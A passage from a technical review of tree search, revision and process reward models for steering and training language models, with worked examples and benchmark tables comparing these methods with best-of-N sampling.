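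Jiang and colleagues use a selection rule that omits the policy's prior and gives a child node $s'$ a bonus of $c\sqrt{\log N(s)/(1+N(s'))}$. They also tried selecting from all the leaves at once, taking any whose value exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. This avoids getting stuck below a poor early choice, but it can waste computation by going deep into a wrong path that scores well. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Monte Carlo tree search to steer Llama3-8B as it wrote summaries, raising its performance score from 1.89 to 2.19 without changing the model's parameters.

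### Branching and pruning in TreeBoN

TreeBoN is a form of beam search designed to generate exactly as many tokens as best-of-N. By default, Qiu and colleagues divide the maximum length into four equal chunks. For a limit of 384 tokens, the policy first writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each. The search scores them, keeps the best 32, and samples four continuations of each to get 128 again. It prunes and branches twice more, and then a reward model selects the best of the 128 full-length responses. Each of the four layers produces 128 chunks of 96 tokens, so the search generates 49,152 tokens in total, the same as best-of-128. The search is speculative because it prunes responses before they are complete.

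Suppose that a quarter of all chunks are good, regardless of what comes before them, and that the scores identify them perfectly. A response written in one go has three good chunks in a row with probability 1/64, so 128 independent samples would include about two such responses. TreeBoN would end with about 128 such responses using the same number of tokens.

Pruning and branching also loosen the coverage limit, which for best-of-128 is a factor of 128. If a response's four chunks have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, the expected number of copies in TreeBoN's final layer is at most

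$$128\,p_1 \times 4p_2 \times 4p_3 \times 4p_4 = 8{,}192\,p_1p_2p_3p_4.$$

A proof that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts therefore has up to an 8 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 0.13 per cent in best-of-128. The chance is that high only if the proof's prefix scores well enough for the search to keep it at every layer, and it falls to zero if the search discards the prefix at any layer.

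Qiu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" and a smaller tree of eight openings. The two best openings both answer that unicorns are mythical. Rejected ones include "Yes, unicorns were considered a mythological creature and easily caught". Another rejected opening treats the legends as fact, and its continuations explain how a maiden could lure a unicorn. One of them later calls the story a myth with a moral, so the early error could still be partly corrected. Both highlighted continuations in the next layer start with the same opening, which shows how quickly a tree can lose variety.

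The tree by itself helped little. When an ordinary reward model scored the chunks, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's response to that of best-of-128 in 50.5 per cent of comparisons at a limit of 192 tokens and 51.7 per cent at 384. With scores derived from a DPO-trained model, the figures were 63.6 and 62.2 per cent, but the advantage disappeared at 768 tokens, where the win rate was 51.3 per cent. The DPO-derived scores can only compare responses of equal length, which is one reason TreeBoN cuts the text into equal chunks.

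An older method, speculative rejection, stops weak samples early but doesn't branch from the strong ones. Qiu and colleagues treat it as a special case of their tree, with two layers and one child per node. In the four-step example, it corresponds to the reduction from 64 steps to 30, but not the further reduction to 8.

### Sampling, feedback and revision in PRS

A search can also branch from finished responses. A node is then a complete response, and its children are revised versions of it. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, PRS, which divides a budget of N responses between first drafts and revisions:

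1. The policy samples $N_0$ responses to the prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The search selects the highest-scoring response.
3. The policy writes feedback on that response, suggesting how to improve it.
4. The policy samples $N_1 = N - N_0$ revisions, given the prompt, the selected response and the feedback, and the reward model scores these too.
5. The search merges the drafts and revisions and returns the highest-scoring response of all.

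With N = 32, an even split gives 16 drafts and 16 revisions. Suppose the best draft of the landlord note describes the leak politely but makes no specific request. The feedback might be to propose a day for the plumber, and the 16 revisions would be different attempts to do so. The search can also run for more rounds, revising the best response so far in each one.

The prompt can include a preference, such as a request for a short answer. The preference guides the drafts, feedback and revisions, and the reward model can also use it. Both the preference and the feedback are optional. Ye and Ng left out both when they compared the search with independent sampling on two benchmarks, so the policy just revised its best draft.

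Merging the two sets limits the damage when revision fails, because the search still returns the draft if every revision is worse. Only half the budget goes to independent samples, but for normally distributed scores, the best of 16 is on average only about 0.3 standard deviations below the best of 32. If the revisions score well as a group, the gain can be much larger than this loss. But all of them descend from one draft, and if that draft scored highly for a bad reason, they may all inherit the fault.

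A search can choose its starting points less greedily. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a tree search in which each node is a complete program that serves as a reward function for training an agent. Some branches make local changes to the parent program, and others combine useful parts of several high-scoring programs. To keep the search from converging too early, the language model is also prompted for ideas unlike anything already in the tree.

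### Evolutionary search in DARWIN

DARWIN, a system by Hung and colleagues, rewrites the prompt and prunes partial responses. Its archive starts with only the user's instruction. In each cycle, it draws an instruction from the archive, and the language model writes several variants by rephrasing it or adding detail. The model then starts a response to each variant. A reward model scores the partial responses at regular intervals (every 40 tokens in the main experiments), and the search replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best, which can then continue in different ways. At the end of the cycle, the instructions that most often led to top-scoring text enter the archive if they did better than the instruction they came from.

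The reward model always scores a response against the user's original instruction. So if a mutation changes "cats" to "dogs" in a request for a story about cats, the resulting story should score badly and be dropped from the search.

Hung and colleagues tested the two parts separately with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each response with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Every method in this table generated 15 responses per prompt.

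| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-15 | 30.7% | 29.9% | 2,023 |
| Pruning only | 27.2% | 32.6% | 1,715 |
| Mutation only | 32.4% | 26.7% | 2,472 |
| DARWIN (both) | 33.9% | 30.5% | 2,211 |

Mutated instructions produced longer answers, which raised the plain win rate and lowered the length-corrected one. Pruning had the opposite effect. DARWIN beat best-of-15 by 3.2 points on the plain win rate but by only 0.6 on the length-corrected one, so longer answers may account for much of its apparent gain. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to write the mutated instructions and score partial responses.

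### Branching on prefixes or on revisions

The two kinds of branching suit different errors. A search over prefixes can keep a good beginning and replace what follows, but it can't change an early sentence without discarding everything after it. A revision can change any part of a response. If the best note to the landlord has one wrong date near the top, revising it is far simpler than regenerating everything from just before the date.

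Prefix branching takes less compute per new candidate, because the policy generates only the continuation and can reuse its stored computations for the shared beginning. Revision normally requires the policy to process the draft and perhaps some feedback, then generate the whole response again. The advantage of revision is that the reward model scores only complete responses, the kind of text it was trained on.

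Prefix search and revision also differ in which responses they can reach. In a plain prefix search such as TreeBoN, every step is a sample that the policy could have drawn from the original prompt. Selection makes rare combinations of steps more common, but it can't produce a step the policy never writes. A revision comes from a different distribution because the policy is also given a draft. A policy might produce a certain note once in 10,000 attempts from the prompt alone, but once in ten when it only has to add a missing sentence. Revision works only if the policy can use the draft to improve the response, and a reward model that favours length or flattery will give higher scores to revisions that simply add more of either.

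## Scoring a response that is not finished

A prefix search has to put a number on text that stops halfway. Researchers call this number a step score, but the phrase covers three different quantities:

- *Correctness* is whether the latest step is right, given that the earlier ones are. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) treats it as a probability and multiplies the probabilities of all the steps to get the chance that the whole solution is right.
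- *Value* is the chance of success if the policy continues from this point.
- A *fragment score* is whatever a reward model trained on finished responses happens to return for an unfinished one.

Suppose the prompt asks for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5, which is 1. One solution begins with the fact that $7^{100}$ has 85 digits. This is correct but doesn't help find the remainder, and a weak policy continuing from there might round the number to $3.2 \times 10^{84}$ and answer 0. Another solution begins with the false statement that 7 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, when the remainder is actually 2. But $3^4 = 81$ leaves a remainder of 1, and so does $2^4 = 16$, so a policy that makes no further mistakes still answers 1. The wrong step therefore has a higher value than the correct one. A fragment score might be highest for a third opening that restates the question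 neatly, announces a plan and contains no mathematics.

A search needs the value to decide which prefix to extend. Developers making training data also care about correctness, because a policy trained on the solution with the false remainder learns the incorrect step along with the correct answer.

The value of a partial response also depends on which model completes it. A strong model would drop the remark about 85 digits and start again, so the same prefix can have a value near 1 with one model and near 0 with another.

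Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that multiplying step scores to score a whole solution makes sense if they measure correctness, but not if they measure value. If the policy has a 0.5 chance of success after each of four steps, the product is 0.06, but the chance of success is still 0.5. The value estimate at the last step already accounts for the earlier steps.

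### Step labels from people and from rollouts

The direct way to find out whether each step of a solution is correct is to pay people to label it. The usual source of these labels is PRM800K, a public dataset. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that annotators only need to find the first wrong step, because the steps before it count as correct and the later ones as incorrect. Labeling is still slow and expensive.

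Rollouts make it possible to label steps without annotators. The policy completes the solution $K$ times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes two labels computed from the results. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, which estimates the value. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

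With few rollouts, both labels are noisy. If the true value is $v$, the soft label has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{K}},$$

which is 0.18 for $v = 0.5$ and $K = 8$. Four successes in 8 are compatible with any true value from about 0.16 to 0.84, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Suppose a search compares a prefix worth 0.7 with one worth 0.5, using 8 rollouts for each. The worse prefix gets more successes 14 per cent of the time and ties another 14 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

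The hard label errs differently because it marks a step "correct" if any of the 8 rollouts succeeds. All 8 fail with probability $(1-v)^8$, so a correct step from which the policy succeeds one time in ten is labelled "wrong" 43 per cent of the time. A wrong step from which the policy still reaches the right answer one time in five is labelled "correct" 83 per cent of the time.

Running eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. A method called OmegaPRM needs fewer because it uses binary search to find the first error. If any rollout from the middle step succeeds, it searches the second half, and otherwise it searches the first half. A ten-step solution then needs at most four checks, or 32 completions.

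More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but they still estimate a step's value, not whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources. They tested each scorer on best-of-8 selection across seven sets of mathematics problems and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one.

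| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The scorers' ranking reverses between the two tests. The scorer trained on rollout labels was the best at selecting answers and the worst at finding errors. No scorer in the table beat a simple majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2 per cent.

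Zhang and colleagues trace the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Best-of-8 accuracy counts these as successes, so it rewards scorers that overlook the errors. Math-Shepherd, a widely used scorer trained on rollout labels, detected the error in only 14 per cent of such solutions in ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd and several other scorers gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of responses. Such a scorer mostly judges the answer, so it is little help to a search that has to discard partial solutions after the first few lines.

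### Training a model to give the score

Neither people nor rollouts are cheap enough to consult at every node of a large search, so developers train a network to predict the labels. A typical process reward model has the same structure as an ordinary reward model, but it returns a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1 at the end of each step $t$. With $y_t$ as the label, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

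The score's meaning depends on the labels used to train the network. Human labels train it to predict correctness, soft rollout labels value, and hard rollout labels something in between.

Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model. They kept a solution only if the hard rollout labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. When they tried this filter on the 860,000 solutions, it kept about 40 per cent, and a scorer trained on those found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The finished 7-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 per cent in best-of-8 selection. It was built to detect wrong steps, which is relevant to the results other researchers got when they used it to guide a search.

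Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted value instead. Long reasoning traces have no obvious steps, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had also found, so Wang and colleagues cut each trace at four random points. They sampled 14 traces per problem from models of four sizes and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model complete the solution once from each cut. This produced 2.5 million examples after filtering. One completion gives a very noisy estimate of the chance of success from a single prefix (the text before a cut), but the network learns from many similar prefixes at once, and its loss is lowest when it predicts the true chance.

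Some scorers, called *generative* reward models, write about the response before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, which Jiang and colleagues describe, the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes". They trained their scorer only on whether whole solutions were right, but found that it could also judge single steps to some extent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys later versions that write out an analysis first. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to write a note of at most 12 words on each step, followed by +1, 0 or −1, and to treat any step that depends on a wrong one as wrong too.

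Reasoning first seems to help models find errors. In Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 as a judge, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 61.2.

### The score hidden in a DPO-trained model

A model trained by direct preference optimization contains a score for prefixes that nobody trained it to give. Take the exact solution $\pi^*$ of the objective behind DPO. Adding up its probabilities for every response that begins with the prefix $p$, dividing by the reference model's probability of $p$ and taking logarithms gives

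$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, p\right] - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The left side is easy to compute by summing the log-ratios of the probabilities that the two models give each token of the prefix. The first term on the right is a kind of value, an average over the reference model's completions of $p$. The last term is the same for every prefix of one prompt, so this sum ranks those prefixes by value. In Qiu and colleagues' token-by-token version of the result, each token's log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ equals the change in value from adding that token.

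This value is higher than the plain average of the rewards. If half the completions earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the average is 0.5, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.93. The formula assumes that training has reached the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

This score guided the search well in the TreeBoN experiments, but tree search didn't always do better than using the score to choose among independent samples. At a limit of 192 tokens, choosing among independent samples with the DPO-derived score won 64.9 per cent of comparisons against ordinary best-of-128, about the same as the full tree search at 63.6 per cent. At 384 tokens, the tree search won 62.2 per cent and choosing among independent samples won only 51.3 per cent, so branching helped at that limit.

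Results in mathematics are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested two scorers, both named EurusPRM, that derive step rewards in a similar way from labels on whole responses. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues also fed the solutions one step at a time to a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on finished responses, and it scored 38.9. Fragment scores can therefore be more informative than the ones Qiu and colleagues measured.

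### A direct test of guided search

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, asked whether a good process reward model makes tree search better than best-of-N. They start from what a score can be trusted for:

- If the score ranks next steps by their true value, the search should be greedy: sample next steps, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat.
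- If the score is reliable only for finished responses, the search should look for the finished response with the highest score and ignore the scores along the way.
- If scores for unfinished responses are informative but noisy, following them generally helps, but it is unclear what exactly the search should maximise.

They also designed a rule for when greedy search should stop sampling next steps. The search draws another step only if the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds a fixed penalty per sample. Suppose the best score is 0.7, the penalty is 0.05, and a new step is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.1, so the search samples again, and it stops once it finds a step that scores 0.9.

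The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The tests covered 23 sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to the American competition AIME.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score of last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 samples | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy, 6 samples per step | 71.6% | 56 |
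| Greedy, 20 samples per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Greedy with the stopping rule | 70.5–71.4% | 90–143 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 samples each | 71.8–71.9% | 202–210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

None of the search methods beat best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search showed no statistically significant difference from it, but beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8 and Monte Carlo tree search eleven times as many. Greedy search with 6 samples per step generated the fewest tokens but did significantly worse than best-of-8. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished response anywhere in the tree, reached a finished response only about half the time.

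One odd result lowers the mean for Monte Carlo tree search. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 31.7 per cent against 74.0 for best-of-8. On the other 22 sets it averaged 73.0 per cent against 72.6. The low score looks more like a failure on one format than a general weakness, but a gain of 0.4 percentage points on the other sets is still tiny for eleven times the tokens.

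Cinquin and colleagues blame the scorer. At least one of the eight samples was correct for 79.8 per cent of problems, so the policy could write many correct solutions that the scorer failed to pick. The score's correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the scorer was trained on, than on the other problem sets. Monte Carlo tree search used scores only for finished responses, which would explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that this scorer is most reliable on finished responses and that its intermediate scores are useful but unreliable.

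The falling correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect value function correlates less with the outcome early on, when the outcome isn't settled yet. If half of all openings have a value of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, a perfect score has a correlation of only 0.22 with success. The greedy results are stronger evidence. If the score had ranked steps by value, going from 6 to 20 samples per step should have raised accuracy, but it didn't.

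The scorer was also mismatched to the test, because it was trained to spot wrong steps, while the searches need an estimate of where a prefix is likely to lead. It could properly give a high score to the true remark that $7^{100}$ has 85 digits, whether or not that helps reach the answer. The study covers one policy and one scorer, though Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from any scorer with the same faults.

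### Would a better scorer change the result?

Other researchers have also found that extra search with this family of scorers adds little or no accuracy. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), beam search with a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scorer solved 74.8 per cent of a 500-problem sample of MATH with 4 continuations per prefix and 75.8 per cent with 12. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested the 72-billion-parameter version on data analysis rather than mathematics, and accuracy went from 33.6 to 30.9 to 32.4 per cent as the search budget grew. A scorer trained for data analysis beat all the alternatives at every budget.

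Scorers that are better at finding errors also tend to guide search better, at least when the policy is weak. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compared six scorers. Replacing Math-Shepherd with a Skywork scorer whose ProcessBench score was twice as high raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 40–41 per cent to 50–54 per cent, depending on the search setting. The same replacement raised a stronger Qwen model's accuracy from 78–79 per cent to 80–82 per cent.

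Wang and colleagues provide the most direct support for the reply. They compared search with independent sampling, limiting both to 256 responses, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four mathematics competitions. Both methods chose the final answer by a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the responses that give each answer.

| Scorer | Independent samples | Search | Gain from search |
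|---|---|---|---|
| Value model trained on rollouts | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |

Search helped when the scorer had been trained on traces like the ones it had to judge, but it added almost nothing with the off-the-shelf scorers, much as Cinquin and colleagues found. At least part of the gain came from the value model's guidance, since choosing which partial responses to keep at random, with the same final vote, gave lower accuracy. The Bradley–Terry model guided search fairly well even though it had learned only to compare responses, which suggests that suitable data mattered as much as predicting value.

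The gain is modest, and the value model's two figures have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The search scored blocks of 4,096 tokens, and smaller blocks worked worse. It showed no such benefit when the final response was chosen by highest score instead of by vote. This is a problem for open-ended writing, such as landlord notes, where there is no common answer to vote for. The value model's scores also reflected the small policy that had produced its rollouts. When it guided a 14-billion-parameter model, search beat a plain majority vote by only 1.4 points.

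*KARL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that answers questions by looking up documents. Its developers trained a value model on the agent's own rollouts and used it to choose between two continuations at each branch. With a weighted vote at the end, the search reached 70.4 per cent on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, above the score where independent sampling levelled off. Again, picking the highest-scoring response did worse than voting.

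A search can also get more from the scorer it already has. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, changed only the rule for choosing which prefixes to keep. Ordinary beam search tends to keep the ones the scorer has overrated. Their rule also penalises prefixes for resembling each other, on the assumption that the scorer makes similar mistakes on similar text. They allowed every method 64 parallel responses and tested two small policies on the 500-problem sample of MATH:

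| Policy | Best-of-64 | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Their average improvement over ordinary beam search is 17 to 35 per cent in relative terms, but smaller in absolute terms. Much of it comes from AIME, where a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent means about two more problems solved out of 30.

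Generative scorers may be the most promising way to judge steps accurately, given o1-mini's lead on ProcessBench, but that benchmark tests finding errors, which is different from predicting value. The scorers must also improve the search enough to justify the extra tokens they use. If a scorer writes 200 tokens of analysis about every 100-token step, the search uses three times as many tokens as the steps alone, and best-of-N could use those extra tokens to generate more samples.

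## What is taken from a search tree for training

Best-of-N produces one good response and many rejected ones. A tree search also scores several ways of continuing the same text, so it might yield better training data even when it finds no better answer than independent sampling.

Here is a small tree for the landlord prompt, with scores between 0 and 1. The search sampled two openings, then two endings for each. Every ending completes a note, and an opening's value is the average score of the notes below it.

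```
Prompt (0.45)
├── A: The kitchen tap has been leaking since Monday. (0.6)
│   ├── A1: Could you send a plumber this week? (0.9)
│   └── A2: I thought you might like to know. (0.3)
└── B: Our agreement makes you responsible for repairs. (0.3)
    ├── B1: Please have the leaking kitchen tap fixed. (0.5)
    └── B2: Fix the kitchen tap or I stop paying rent. (0.1)
```

### Examples, pairs and labels

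The simplest choice is to fine-tune the policy on only the best finished note, A+A1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images and often mentions objects that aren't there. Before training, 31.2 per cent of its descriptions on one benchmark contained such errors. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of its own descriptions reduced this to 30.6 per cent, while fine-tuning on 10,000 of the best descriptions from a tree search reduced it to 15.4 per cent. However, the search checked descriptions against a list of the objects in each image, so the gain may come more from that check than from branching.

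Siblings, which are alternative next steps from the same node, give preference pairs. The tree above contains three: A over B, A1 over A2, and B1 over B2. Chen and colleagues use only siblings along the best path, so they would keep the first two if the values in each pair differ by at least 0.05. They also pair the best complete response with the worst, here A+A1 with B+B2. *VeruSteer* (2026), which trains a model to choose what to repair next in code for the verification tool Verus, pairs whole paths through a tree. The preferred path is the one that ends in verified code or, if both do, the one that gets there in fewer rounds. One tree can supply up to 1,000 pairs.

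Node values can serve as labels for a reward model. Each prefix becomes a training example, with the label 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a version that discounts the final reward for each remaining step, so an early step gets a lower label than a late one on the same successful path. *MASPRM* (2025), a process reward model for multi-agent systems, can learn either from the values or from the ranking of siblings. The ranking method removes siblings with identical text, compares up to four of the highest-valued with up to four of the lowest, and keeps at most eight pairs per tree.

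A search over revisions instead pairs a draft with its revision. Suppose the policy revises A+A2 by replacing the last sentence with "Could a plumber come on Thursday?" and the new note scores 0.8. A+A2 then becomes the worse response and the new note the better one.

### Why a shared prefix should help

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong with independent samples. The prompt asks for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". One sample retells *Little Red Riding Hood* and another *Hansel and Gretel*. If only one has the right ending, training on the pair exposes the policy to that difference along with hundreds of irrelevant ones.

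The DPO loss shows what a shared prefix changes. It depends on the difference between the two responses' shifts, where a shift $s$ is the increase in log-probability since training began. If both responses begin with the prefix $p$ and continue with $a$ and $b$, the difference is

$$\big[s(p) + s(a \mid p)\big] - \big[s(p) + s(b \mid p)\big] = s(a \mid p) - s(b \mid p).$$

The shared prefix A cancels in the DPO loss for the pair A+A1 and A+A2, so the loss depends only on the two closing sentences. If the notes were independent samples, the losing note would probably describe the leak in its own words, and DPO would lower the probability of that good description along with the bad ending. *Branch2Skill* (2026) relies on the same property to write advice for agents. It gives a model a shared prefix, the chosen next step and a few sibling steps with their outcomes, so the model's feedback can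 address one decision.

Revision pairs can have even more in common, because a revision may keep text on both sides of the change. The shared words after an edit don't cancel exactly, since their probabilities depend on the edited text. In SPaR, the policy samples several responses, and a second copy of the model, the refiner, picks out those that break an instruction. The refiner then grows a tree of revisions from each failure until one passes the refiner's own check. The original failure and the successful revision form a DPO pair for the policy, and the refiner is fine-tuned on its own judgements and successful revisions. After three rounds of 10,000 prompts each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo's 81.3 per cent on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check.

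### Noise at the branching point

A sibling pair concentrates training on one step, so a wrong label teaches the policy a wrong preference at that step. The usual method of pairing the siblings with the highest and lowest estimated values makes wrong labels more likely. Suppose a node has four children, each with a true value of 0.5, and the search estimates each value from 8 rollouts. The highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 0.36 on average, so the pair will appear to show a large difference between two equally good steps.

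A minimum gap helps only if it is larger than this noise. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) notes that 8 rollouts cannot resolve differences smaller than 0.125. It estimates each prefix's usefulness with several models and discards uncertain comparisons, including those where the models disagree about which prefix is more useful. Only 3.7 per cent of the candidate pairs were uncertain by its rule.

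### Step-level pairs in Xie et al.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of taking step-level preference pairs from tree search. The method scores each step by whether the finished answer is correct and by the policy's confidence in the reasoning so far. At each depth, it pairs the highest-value child with the lowest-value child, so a tree of depth five yields five pairs. It trains the policy on these pairs with DPO, then searches again with the updated policy.

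To allow for noisy values, they soften each label according to the visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ of the better and worse step:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l},$$

where $h$ is the difference between the two shifts. If the search visited the better step 6 times and the worse one twice, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)$ equals 0.75, so training stops widening the gap at that point. Ordinary DPO would keep widening it. If the search visited the supposedly worse step more often, $\alpha$ exceeds one half and the loss favours that step instead.

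Xie and colleagues compared these pairs with pairs of whole, independently sampled responses at a similar compute budget. They used a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on mathematics and code. ARC-Challenge consists of science exam questions, and CommonSenseQA consists of questions about everyday knowledge.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
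| Pairs of whole responses | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Step-level pairs from a tree | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

Step-level pairs scored about a point higher on two tests and slightly lower on MATH. The large gain on CommonSenseQA is less impressive than it looks, because fine-tuning directly on the answers, with no reasoning, reached 79.3 per cent.

Noisy labels may explain the result on MATH. When Xie and colleagues gave the search the reference solutions, the accuracy of the training signal rose from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent, and the trained model's score on MATH rose from 32.2 to 34.7. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), which appeared a month after their paper, extracts the same kind of pair, a partial solution with two next steps and their values.

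### A controlled test by Kim et al.

Xie and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of shared prefixes, because the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They generated 48,000 prompts, each combining four to six constraints from a set of 23 that code can check. One prompt requires a story about a boy lost in a shopping mall, with more words in each sentence than in the one before.

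For each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced either 64 independent responses or a search tree up to five steps deep. Kim and colleagues formed preference pairs from both sources and trained the same model on each set with DPO. To make a pair from the tree, they took two siblings and completed each with one of its rollouts, so the responses share a beginning but can differ after that. They matched the two sets on the number of pairs, the number of distinct prompts, and the number of constraints that the better and worse responses met.

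The scorer was mainly a verifier and used no learned reward model. The policy's own evaluation counted a little during the search, but code alone determined which responses went into the final pairs.

The table shows 8 of the 24 comparisons. Each score is the percentage of responses that met every constraint, on either IFEval or a harder test with four constraints per prompt. The untrained model scored 71.71 on IFEval and 27.77 on the harder test.

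| Constraints per training prompt | Met by better / worse response | IFEval, independent | IFEval, tree | Harder test, independent | Harder test, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 / 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 | 37.49 | 39.16 |
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 | 35.02 | 39.05 |
| 4 | 3 / 0 | 80.06 | 79.39 | 39.25 | 39.15 |
| 5 | 5 / 4 | 74.18 | 75.15 | 33.38 | 34.88 |
| 5 | 4 / 1 | 78.95 | 78.63 | 39.40 | 39.21 |
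| 5 | 4 / 3 | 75.64 | 77.40 | 32.98 | 37.63 |
| 6 | 6 / 4 | 76.09 | 76.26 | 35.68 | 35.81 |
| 6 | 5 or 6 / 1 to 4 | 78.48 | 79.01 | 37.82 | 40.58 |

Across all 24 comparisons, tree pairs did better 19 times on IFEval, by an average of 0.5 points, and 22 times on the harder test, by an average of 1.6 points. Kim and colleagues call the gain consistent but "not enough to warrant the complexity of MCTS in ordinary settings".

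The size of the gain depends on how far apart the two responses' scores are. Among the training sets with four or five constraints per prompt, tree pairs gained 3.2 points on the harder test when the better response met one more constraint than the worse one, but only 0.9 when it met three more. This fits the argument about shared prefixes, since a difference of one constraint is easy to lose among the irrelevant differences between two independent responses. Pairing independent responses whose scores are far apart may also solve this problem, and it takes less compute. The highest IFEval score in the comparisons, 80.06, came from independent samples.

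The tree's advantage also seems to come more from the comparisons than from the winning responses. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only on the better responses to four-constraint prompts, the model trained on tree data scored 73.30 on IFEval and 29.70 on the harder test, while the model trained on independent samples scored 74.77 and 28.17. Training on the full pairs raised all four scores, and the model trained on tree data then scored higher on both tests.

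With independent sampling, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 4 to 32 steadily improved the pairs, but going from 32 to 64 made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest using tree pairs where correctness is hard to quantify, because results with these pairs varied less from one training set to another, but their experiment doesn't test that case. Sibling pairs depend above all on reliable values at each branch, and those values would be less reliable with a learned reward model in place of code.

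### Using the tree inside reinforcement learning

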